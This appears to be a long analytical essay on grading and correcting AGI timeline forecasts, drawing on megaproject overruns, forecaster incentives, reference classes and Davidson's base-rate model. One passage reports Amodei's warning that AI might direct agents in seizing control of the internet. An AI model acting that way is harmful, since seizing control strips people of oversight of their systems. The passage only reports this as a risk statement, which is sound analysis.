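People also judge forecasts unfairly when they confuse one point of a probability distribution with another. In 2011 Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks predictions, lists 2018 as the predicted arrival and marks the forecast as incorrect, even though Legg had given a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would not arrive by then.

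A *target* is a date that somebody is trying to meet, whether or not they expect to meet it. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. The company could recommend that target without believing the country would reach it. A construction schedule is also partly a target, so part of its overrun may be the difference between what the owner wanted and what the engineers privately expected.

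### The schedule ratio

Once a claim has a statement date and a promised date, its lateness fits into one number:

schedule ratio = (actual date − statement date) ÷ (promised date − statement date)

If someone says in January 2020 that a system will exist by January 2022, and it appears in January 2023, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers the rule of thumb that whatever the heads of AI companies recently said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. That corresponds to ratios between 1 and 3, though only for claims with short deadlines.

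If an event hasn't happened yet, the forecaster can use today's date in place of the actual one, but the result is only a lower bound, which rises every day until the event occurs. Leaving such claims out makes a record look better than it is. Suppose ten people each promise something within two years. Three years later, six of the promises have come true, with an average ratio of 1.0, and four are still outstanding. If only the six are counted, people seem to keep their promises on time. But each of the other four has a ratio of at least 1.5, so the average for all ten must be at least 1.2 and could be far higher. The median is safer here because it depends only on the fifth and sixth fastest, both of which have already happened. The average delay for thesis students had the same problem because some never handed in.

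Simple hit-or-miss scorecards can also mislead while many forecasts are still open. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. Its success rate of 20 percent ignores the six open forecasts, three of which it rated as on track. If those three come true before anything else settles, the rate will rise to 50 percent. Recording only a miss also leaves out whether the event came a month late or never happened, which is what someone correcting a date most needs to know.

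AGI is the extreme case. Unless one accepts Huang's announcement, every AGI claim is either still open or past its deadline, so a list of completed cases would be empty.

### Three claims in December 2026

Anthropic told the White House in 2025 to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg, November 2026). The investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital ended the predictions in the 2026 *State of AI Report* with the words "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines whether anyone could grade that claim.

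| | Anthropic | Legg | Benaich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of statement | 6 March 2025 | 25 November 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| Speaker | Developer | Co-founder of a developer | Investor |
| Event | "Powerful AI" with four listed abilities | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | "AGI", with no definition |
| Date or probability | Late 2026 or early 2027, no probability | 65 percent before 2028 | 2027, no probability |
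| Stage | Capability | Capability | Unclear |
| Test of success | None | A broad set of tasks, then months of searching for weaknesses | None |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Open | Open, almost 13 months left | Open, almost 13 months left |

Anthropic described powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person working at a computer, work on complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The company didn't explain who would judge the Nobel standard, or what to conclude if a system had only three of the four abilities.

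Anthropic has stated the date with varying certainty. In its public announcement, it wrote that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Both cite an October 2024 essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* recounts. Five months after the essay, the announcement presented what had been an earliest plausible date as the expected one. In the submission, Anthropic also predicts without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which would allow until January 2029.

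By 5 December 2026, 639 days had passed since the submission. The lower bound on the schedule ratio is therefore 0.85 if "early 2027" ends in March, 0.62 if the deadline is the end of 2027, and 0.45 if it is the end of the administration. The claim isn't overdue on any of these readings. Anthropic's later statements are looser. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or possibly considerably further. On its policy page, Anthropic now expects such systems "in the next few years".

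Of the three claims, only Legg's has both a probability and a test. Legg explained the test in an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A system would have to pass on all typical human cognitive tasks, and teams with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. Nobody has named the tasks or the teams. The months of searching also complicate the deadline, since a system built in October 2027 might not pass until 2028. If 2028 arrives without minimal AGI, that won't show Legg was wrong, because Legg gave that outcome a 35 percent chance, and judging a forecaster who gives probabilities takes many forecasts.

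Legg's forecast date has hardly changed, but it has become a much bolder claim. TIME traces his 50 percent estimate for 2028 back more than two decades, and he repeated it in the interview about minimal AGI. At the end of 2011, he described the forecast as a lognormal curve, which has a long late tail, with a mode of 2025 and an average of 2028. On that curve, if human-level AI had not appeared by late November 2026, the chance of its appearing before 2028 would be only about 15 percent. Legg now gives a 65 percent chance. Recent progress must have impressed him a great deal, unless minimal AGI is an easier target than the human-level AI of his 2011 forecast.

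Benaich's prediction is harder to grade than the others in the same report. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* scores its own predictions each year, and the previous ten produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to score, and by Huang's standard AGI had already arrived a month before Benaich made the prediction. The deadline is also uncertain, because the report's predictions cover the 12 months to October 2027, while the year runs to December.

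Most investors never name a year for AGI, but a plan to recover their money can imply one. In an invented example, an investor spends $100 million on AI servers at the start of 2026 and expects them to last five years. After running costs, the servers earn $10 million a year with ordinary AI and would earn $40 million a year with AGI. If AGI arrives after T years, the total is 10T + 40(5 − T) million dollars, which reaches 100 million only if T is 3⅓ or less. The plan therefore implies AGI by the end of April 2029, and in December 2026 that deadline would still be more than two years away.

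That date refers to deployment, because the servers earn the extra money only once customers are paying for AGI. If customers took a year to adopt it, the capability would have to exist by April 2028. The plan doesn't define AGI. Revenue is the natural test, but a poor one, because a shortage of servers could raise earnings without AGI, and competition could hold them down after AGI arrived. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use AI companies' revenue to help forecast when AI will automate coding, but they prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.

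April 2029 is the latest AGI could arrive for the investor to break even, and the investor may not think AGI is likely by then. The servers would earn $200 million if AGI arrived on the first day and $50 million if it did not arrive within the five years. If these were the only two possibilities, a one-in-three chance of the first would be enough to make the expected earnings equal the $100 million cost.

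## Judging the forecaster's incentives

An investor who needs AGI by 2029 to break even has a reason to tell others it will arrive by then. The date may still be right and the investor sincere, but anyone correcting the date needs some idea of why it might be wrong. Researchers blame megaproject overruns on both honest optimism, mainly the planning fallacy, and *strategic misrepresentation*, in which people deliberately understate cost or time, or overstate benefits, to win approval or money.

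The two causes call for different remedies. A better method helps planners who want accurate estimates, but those who knowingly hide the likely cost need different incentives. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) suggested that local authorities should pay part of any overrun, and that private financiers should provide at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. They also wanted independent reviewers to check forecasts, and thought criminal penalties might be justified in the worst cases.

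They recommended reference class forecasting as a remedy for both optimism and deceit, since a percentage taken from past outcomes corrects for whatever mixture of the two produced them. But a promoter who knows that the Treasury will add 40 percent can lower the first estimate to offset it.

### The argument from one-sided errors

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) made the best-known case that deception explains low cost estimates, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. Of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, 86 percent cost more than estimated at the decision to build, and the average overrun was 28 percent. The researchers argued that if estimating were merely difficult, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and forecasters would have improved with practice. The data showed no improvement over 70 years.

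Although optimism could explain why the errors were one-sided, the researchers found it hard to believe that a whole profession had deceived itself for 70 years without noticing. They concluded that low estimates persist because projects that look cheap are more likely to be funded and the penalties for bad estimates are small. They called the underestimates lies, but acknowledged that they had not provided final proof.

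Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on American public transport schemes, and many described having to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Flyvbjerg reported British interviews in which a planner said that planners often know a budget is too low, but also know that a higher one would reduce the chance of national funding. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes an engineer who told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

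The argument about learning is weaker. The researchers knew the year of decision for only 111 of the projects, and they found no statistically significant trend (p = 0.22). These overruns vary so widely that the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement, although the later study of large dams found no improvement either.

In a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg in the *Harvard Business Review*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo also disputed the assumption that experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes. Kahneman's curriculum team is a good counterexample, because its expert ignored the record of comparable teams when making an estimate that only colleagues would see.

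Kahneman and Flyvbjerg continued the discussion in private, and Kahneman interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York. They eventually agreed that both optimism and misrepresentation play a part. Optimism dominates when little is at stake, as in a laboratory experiment, and misrepresentation matters more as the money and political pressure increase.

### How honest estimates can produce overruns

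Most projects can go over budget even when forecasters are neither dishonest nor optimistic. Suppose three towns each want a bridge that would really cost £100 million. Each town's engineers independently make an honest estimate, which is equally likely to be £80 million or £120 million, and the government funds the proposal with the lowest estimate. All three estimates will be too high only one time in eight. The winning bridge therefore goes over budget 87.5 percent of the time, close to the 86 percent in the real data.

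In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this happens whenever estimates influence which projects go ahead. They took 461 Swedish road and rail proposals, treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. On average, the selected projects went about 15 percent over budget when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and about 30 percent over when it was 50 percent. Published studies of transport projects report average overruns between 0 and 50 percent, so selection could account for much of the usual overrun.

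Because of this selection effect, one-sided errors don't show that forecasters lied. Selection also helps explain why forecasters wouldn't learn, since nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have cost. But it produces smaller overruns as estimates become more precise, so it doesn't fully explain why decades of better methods made no visible difference, and it doesn't explain the planners' admissions at all. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

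A similar selection effect may apply to AGI forecasts. If investors prefer founders who expect AGI soonest, the heads of the best-funded companies will tend to give early dates even if every founder is sincere.

Critics also object that projects change after approval. The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the finished line was not the one in the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered in 2002 that promoters often leave such items out at first because a cheap plan is more likely to go ahead. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, also traced such changes to planners' bias. This explanation is convincing for railway fences but much less so for a change that no planner could have foreseen. The equivalent for AGI is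 a change of definition. A company can meet its date by lowering its standard, or look late after raising it even though its research is on schedule, so its claim has to be judged by the definition originally given with it.

Intent is even harder to establish. Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, criticised Flyvbjerg's claim that the projects with the most misleading estimates win approval. Testing it would require the same figures for rejected projects, which Flyvbjerg did not have. They added that some planners' admissions of lying don't show that lying is the main cause of overruns. If every planner had denied lying, they argued, a believer in the theory could have counted the denials as more lies. They also found that Norwegian politicians often ignored planners' analyses, so planners had less to gain from distorting them.

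### When each cause dominates

Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2009) ask whether forecasters get frequent, clear feedback on similar cases and whether they gain from being accurate, instead of asking whether a wrong forecast was an error or a lie.

| | Forecasters gain from accuracy | Forecasters gain from a slanted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Good feedback** | Weather forecasters: little bias | Video game companies announcing release dates: mainly deception |
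| **Poor feedback** | Owners of small start-ups: mainly optimism | Railways and first-of-a-kind chemical plants: both |

In one study, a third of entrepreneurs thought they were certain to succeed, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. They were mostly risking their own money, so they had little reason to pretend. Game companies release many titles and know how long development takes, but they keep announcing release dates they miss, apparently to stop customers from buying a rival's game. The largest errors occur where feedback is poor and forecasters gain from slanting the result. A RAND study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates.

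The best evidence that incentives matter comes from comparing railways with roads. Rail schemes usually compete for grants, while road builders often receive a block of money to divide among projects. In a study of traffic forecasts for 234 projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road planners also get more practice, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy but is unlikely to explain the difference in admitted slanting.

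AI companies soon find out whether they were right about when their next system would be ready, but they get no such feedback on their AGI dates. They also have a large stake in what people believe, so the model would group those dates with railway forecasts. A railway promoter nearly always benefits from a low estimate, whereas an AI developer can benefit from an early date or a late one, so the model predicts large errors but not their direction.

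### What developers gain from early and late dates

An early date can raise money because investors pay more for a company that may soon have an enormously valuable product. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts also attract talent and signal urgency to regulators. A customer who expects a much better system next year may hesitate to sign a long contract with a rival, as with the game companies. An early date also gets a government's attention. In 2025 Anthropic gave the White House its date for powerful AI in the same submission that proposed 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry.

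A late or vague date has advantages too. Legislators feel less pressure to regulate a technology that seems decades away. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models, and their complaint cites company leaders' own warnings ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development," Claims Journal, November 2026). An executive who says dangerous systems are a year away may now be giving plaintiffs evidence.

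Public shareholders are another reason for caution. Anthropic has had them since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). If a company forecasts a specific year and is wrong, shareholders who relied on the date may sue. A phrase such as "in the next few years", which Anthropic's policy page now uses, carries much less risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing for the share sale also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business, so a badly wrong forecast could harm the company even without a lawsuit.

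Developers can have motives to give early or late dates, so a suspicious reader can dismiss any date, an early one as a sales pitch and a late one as an attempt to avoid regulation. Osland and Strand found this problem in the theory of deception. A motive alone is therefore no reason to adjust a developer's date in either direction. A missed date doesn't prove dishonesty either, since sincere forecasters miss dates too.

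### Investors and their spending

Investors who already own AI shares gain when other people come to expect AGI soon, because the price rises whether or not the predicted date is right. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987. Their price more than tripled before cost overruns emerged a year and a half later, then fell by two thirds, so early buyers who sold before the fall profited even though the forecast was badly wrong.

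Investors who still want to buy would prefer that everyone else expect AGI to be a long way off, and a fund manager who never names a year can't get the date wrong. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI may try to move prices even in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. This is easier on long-range questions because few people trade on them.

Spending looks like better evidence than talk. Sarma and colleagues treat it as an implicit forecast, and point out that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. This compares four giant companies with one project, but the difference is still enormous.

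The firms making the largest investments are often the ones making the boldest claims about AGI. Their spending and their forecasts come from the same people and reinforce each other, so the spending does not independently confirm the date. The RAND review makes this point itself, which makes it hard to defend the top rating it gives capital investment in a table that is supposed to rate signals on their consistency and independence.

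Companies may also spend heavily on something they consider unlikely. If a rival's success would cost a company $1 trillion, and spending $100 billion would prevent that loss, a 10 percent chance of AGI is enough to justify the money. Sarma and colleagues mention this fear of rivals, and add that the largest technology companies have few comparably attractive ways to invest their cash. The size of an investment therefore shows that the investor takes AGI seriously, but not when the investor expects it to arrive.

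Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share filing. Most of the difference will have to come from future customers and investors, who will be more willing to provide it if they expect powerful AI soon. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects rapid progress, but they also give it a strong reason to persuade others to expect it.

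### Checks a reader can run

Forecasters' incentives are clearest when their public statements are compared with what they say in private or where the law punishes false statements. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its published budget. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, says that politicians published a figure one eighth of the real budget to win approval, and that the project overran the real budget by only about 100 percent. He was defending his father's reputation, but if his account is right, most of the overrun against the published budget came from deliberate understatement rather than forecasting error.

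Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 allows a partial comparison of this kind. In September, Amodei had warned that AI might be able to direct a mass of agents in seizing control of the whole internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports this warning alongside the filing, in which the company warned investors that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The public warning is far more specific, but the two are consistent, because companies use the risk section of a filing to list what could go wrong, and readers don't expect it to contain dated forecasts.

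Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. But the filing also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore softened its tone about danger when it had investors to answer to, but kept predicting rapid progress, which is modest evidence that the prediction is sincere.

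A share prospectus is only modest evidence because it can mislead as well. Eurotunnel's prospectus described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The length of a filing is even less informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so much of the length may reflect lawyers' caution about any unfamiliar technology.

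A reader can also compare insiders' forecasts with those of people who have nothing to gain. In an older collection of predictions, AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other fields. It suspected that people who are optimistic about AGI are more likely to choose it as a career, which would make experts' dates too early even if they were honest. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AGI researchers may also have known something that the others didn't, and, as Todd argues, almost everyone has underestimated AI progress in recent years. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, which is evidence against the idea that early dates come mainly from people with a laboratory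 to fund.

More recent comparisons don't show a simple divide between insiders and outsiders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier than the AI experts'. The AI Futures Project sells no AI model, yet its forecasts are about as early as those of some developers. Its members have reputations tied to their "AI 2027" scenario, but according to Sarma and colleagues, one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, which someone protecting that reputation would not do. The project's forecasts became earlier again in November 2026. Early dates from people without a product to sell support a developer's date better than the developer's own spending does, though these forecasters may share friends and sources with the laboratories and so make the same mistakes.

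A reader can also compare forecasts with fundraising. If several companies predicted earlier dates for AGI before each funding round and later dates afterwards, salesmanship would be a likely explanation. Anthropic's wording became firmer between October 2024 and March 2025 and has since become looser. To interpret that change, a reader would have to compare the timing of each statement with the company's funding rounds and its new models, because a real advance could both lead to an earlier forecast and attract investors.

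The share sale should provide a cleaner test, but by 5 December 2026 the shares had been trading for only 16 days. Amodei's September warning covers March to September 2027, and by then it should be clear whether he repeats such dated warnings now that Anthropic has public shareholders.

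## Choosing a reference class

In 1876 the English logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Most Englishmen of fifty lived that long, but most people with consumption did not. Smith belonged to both groups, so the records supported two very different estimates, and statistics alone cannot determine which to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Using only people who belong to both groups does not solve it, because a forecaster can always add another detail, such as Smith's occupation, until Smith is the only member left.

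A developer's date for AGI fits several classes too. It is a builder's forecast of their own project, a software schedule, a target date for a research goal nobody has reached, and a prediction about AI. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) is about forecasting company sales, where analysts can test several classes on past years and keep the one that would have worked best. AI forecasters have no past AGI to test their classes on, so they have to argue for their choice.

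### The dispute over outside views of AI

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued for taking an outside view of something unprecedented. He used "singularity" to mean a sudden change to much faster growth, and counted perhaps four so far: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Their timing suggested that another was perhaps overdue. The number of human hunters had doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth therefore sped up about 270-fold and then about 57-fold. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson estimated a week to a month. He expected critics to find reasons why the next transition would be an exception, as people had done for internet companies.

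Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had debated Hanson at length about how suddenly AI might improve, objected that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) accepted the method for predicting when students will finish their homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, which matched the actual result. Each new essay is much like the earlier ones, so past completion times are excellent evidence about the next. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would not belong to any class of events people have already observed.

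Yudkowsky also complained that everyone picked a different class, which he called *reference class tennis*. A contributor to the LessWrong forum had grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky, if forced to choose, would have grouped it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, where anyone who predicted business as usual would have looked absurdly cautious. In the comments he added that people often look for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and that calling the result an outside view hides why they chose it.

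Hanson replied that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had and was not trying to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as a continuum. Both rely on abstractions, and what matters is how well grounded they are. Outside views tend to use visible features that have proved useful before, while inside views use less visible ones and longer chains of inference. Hanson considered "intelligence" and "self-improving" abstractions too, and wanted to know how other people's forecasts based on them had fared.

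This is a good reply, especially about dates. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and expected only weak, vague predictions from doing so, which don't help someone decide whether to move a forecast from 2028 to 2032. But Hanson's outside views have not done well on dates either. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away and perhaps several, partly because innovation usually consists of many small steps. That now looks far too late. It doesn't strictly contradict his 2008 argument, because he thought computer copies of human brains might bring about the next transition. Still, he had used a different part of history to argue that this transition was "perhaps overdue".

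In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Armstrong (2017) argued that disputes over reference classes end once somebody has a model that explains the data. For example, schools that are rewarded for test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching children more. Anyone who understands why can also work out when this won't happen, without arguing about which past cases are similar. Nobody has such a model for AGI dates. Armstrong was sceptical of trends that run from early humans through farming to future technology, because each stage already has its own explanation. A commenter replied that he had given no strong reason to rule out a common cause.

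He made an exception for outside views about human bias, which can apply to very different subjects because people are biased in the same way about each. The argument from megaprojects to AGI is one of these.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wanted people to stop using the phrase “outside view.” In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class. People also used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, trusting their intuition, and doubting anything that sounded like science fiction. The shared label gave these practices the credibility of reference class forecasting, which researchers had tested. In one of his examples, a person doubles a timeline because they feel that things usually take longer than expected, and admits that they should look for data. Kokotajlo doesn't object to this adjustment,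 but he wants people to call it bias correction.

A critical reviewer on LessWrong replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and had found that the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer preferred to ask speakers what they meant. Kokotajlo thought this sensible but stood by the original advice. Under either rule, anyone correcting an AGI date would need to say which past cases they are using and how late those cases were.

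Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* offers the best defence of reference classes against the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits its view. He argues that classes should start a discussion and that some are plainly more plausible than others. Comparing them also shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. His classes gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, so the choice of class largely determines the answer.

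### Five tests for a class

To correct an AI developer's date, a forecaster needs a class that passes five tests.

1. *The forecasts came from the builders.* The planning fallacy concerns people's own projects.
2. *The records measure time.* The averages for defence and aerospace that Flyvbjerg and colleagues report, for example, are for cost.
3. *The class includes failures.* Projects that people abandoned or have not yet finished belong in it.
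4. *There are enough cases.* Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest a minimum of 20 to 30, and more if possible. The cases should also be reasonably independent of one another.
5. *Whatever delayed the past cases could delay this one.* Bad ground can't hold up a language model, but an optimistic manager can.

Statistics can help with the fifth test. Before calculating its uplifts for the Swiss, Oxford Global Projects checked whether nuclear waste stores, reactors and underground mines belonged together. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* reports that they did not belong together on cost, with a median overrun of zero for the deepest mines and 68 percent for reactors. Median schedule overruns were much closer, at 50 percent for mines and about 40 percent for reactors and waste stores, and the difference was not significant. The researchers left mines out of both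 the cost and schedule classes for consistency. The test had schedule records for only 23 mines, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, such different projects ran late by similar proportions, which gives some support for borrowing a delay estimate from another industry.

They also considered using only first-generation reactors, since a country's first deep repository is a pioneering project too. They found that later reactors went over budget just as badly, so they kept all the reactors.

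Engineers disagree about how different the projects in a reference class can be. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that the method doesn't apply when nuclear plants have radically different designs. However, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), leading institutions have begun to correct their estimates for fusion power plants with data from other large projects, although no commercial fusion plant exists. The standard acknowledges doubts about whether risks carry over from one field to another, but says there is no other practical way to base the correction on evidence. Someone could give the same reason for correcting an AGI date with railway data, but developing AGI is less like building a railway than building a fusion plant is like other large projects.

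| Class | Builders' forecasts? | Measured in time? | Failures included? | Enough cases? | Same causes of delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Optimism, but not building work |
| Large IT | Yes | Yes, for fewer projects | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Defence and aerospace development | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, when technology is immature |
| Ambitious research goals | Sometimes | Often no promised date | Rarely | Few | Yes, if AGI needs a discovery |
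| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, if companies that gave up count | No | Largely |
| Earlier AI forecasts | Some | Yes | Only if open claims count | Many for milestones, none for AGI | Yes |

No class passes every test. Construction and IT have the best records but resemble AI research least, and self-driving cars have the opposite problem.

Defence and aerospace look like a reasonable compromise, because they involve new technology and governments audit them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for the US Congress, found in 2026 that major weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. It also found that some programmes had entered a faster route, meant to take five years, with technology that was not ready for it. AI developers could make the same mistake. But measuring delay would require comparing the 12-year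 average with the time the programmes promised.

NASA looks much more punctual. In GAO's *NASA* (2026), only two of 18 major projects in development reported delays over the past year, totaling two months. All 18 had reached the stage of building and testing their designs, when most of the inventing is over. A laboratory that still has to work out how to build AGI is at an earlier and less predictable stage.

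### A yearly chance of success

A forecaster can also ask how often ambitious research goals succeed, without using anyone's promised date. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should expect. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, which is a stricter definition than being able to do most economically valuable work.

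In the simplest version of the model, as Epoch AI, a research group, explains in a guide to it, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates that chance. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is how often it has risen before. The rule starts by treating every possible chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

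1 ÷ (n + 2)

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 66 and the chance of another failure was 65/66. After that failure, the chance of failing again in 2022 was 66/67, and so on. Multiplying the 16 fractions for 2021 to 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20 percent.

But the same rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the one half with a much lower first-year chance, written 1/N. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years becomes

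m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With N at 300, this gives 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, by 2036.

Davidson based the figure of 1 in 300 on reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He considered this the most relevant class, but knew that a list of successes was biased. To allow for that, he assumed a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. A more optimistic assumption, an even chance within 50 years, corresponds to 1 in 50 and raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 to 12 percent. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about 1 in 170 resolved each year, but Davidson thought this class was the least similar to AGI.

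He got higher central estimates when he counted trials by researchers' work (8 percent) or by computing power (15 percent), because both were growing quickly. After weighting the versions by judgement and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

All of these figures are success rates. They don't measure delay, because they don't take promised dates into account. A 1 in 300 chance per year can't show whether a company that promises AGI in 2028 will need until 2029 or 2040. It is only a starting probability, which forecasters should then adjust using evidence about AI itself.

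Without that evidence, the formula soon gives strange results. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, and the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 will fall to 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 percent. The estimate will have dropped by more than a third since 2020, even though AI has improved enormously, because the only evidence the model uses is whether AGI has arrived. Davidson warned in 2021 that ignoring how close AI was to AGI made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near it, but the same omission now makes them too low.

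Bayes' rule can account for the progress. A probability of 2.6 percent equals odds of 10 to 369. If the advances since 2020 are 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 200 to 369, or a probability of 35 percent. If the advances are 50 times as likely, the probability is 58 percent. Both multipliers are invented, and no dataset contains the right one. But anyone who starts from Davidson's prior has to choose a multiplier, and leaving the prior unchanged means choosing 1, which treats six years of progress as no evidence.

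### Research programmes that named a date

To estimate a delay, a forecaster needs programmes that promised something by a certain time. The table gives the schedule ratios for five famous ones.

| Programme | Promise or target | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | July 1941: material ready by the end of 1943 | First used in August 1945 | 1.65 |
| Apollo | May 1961: Moon landing by the end of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
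| Campaign against cancer | December 1969: cure by July 1976 | Not achieved | At least 8.7 |
| Human Genome Project | October 1990: sequence within 15 years | April 2003 | 0.84 |
| ITER fusion reactor | November 2006: first operation in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 | At least 2.0 |

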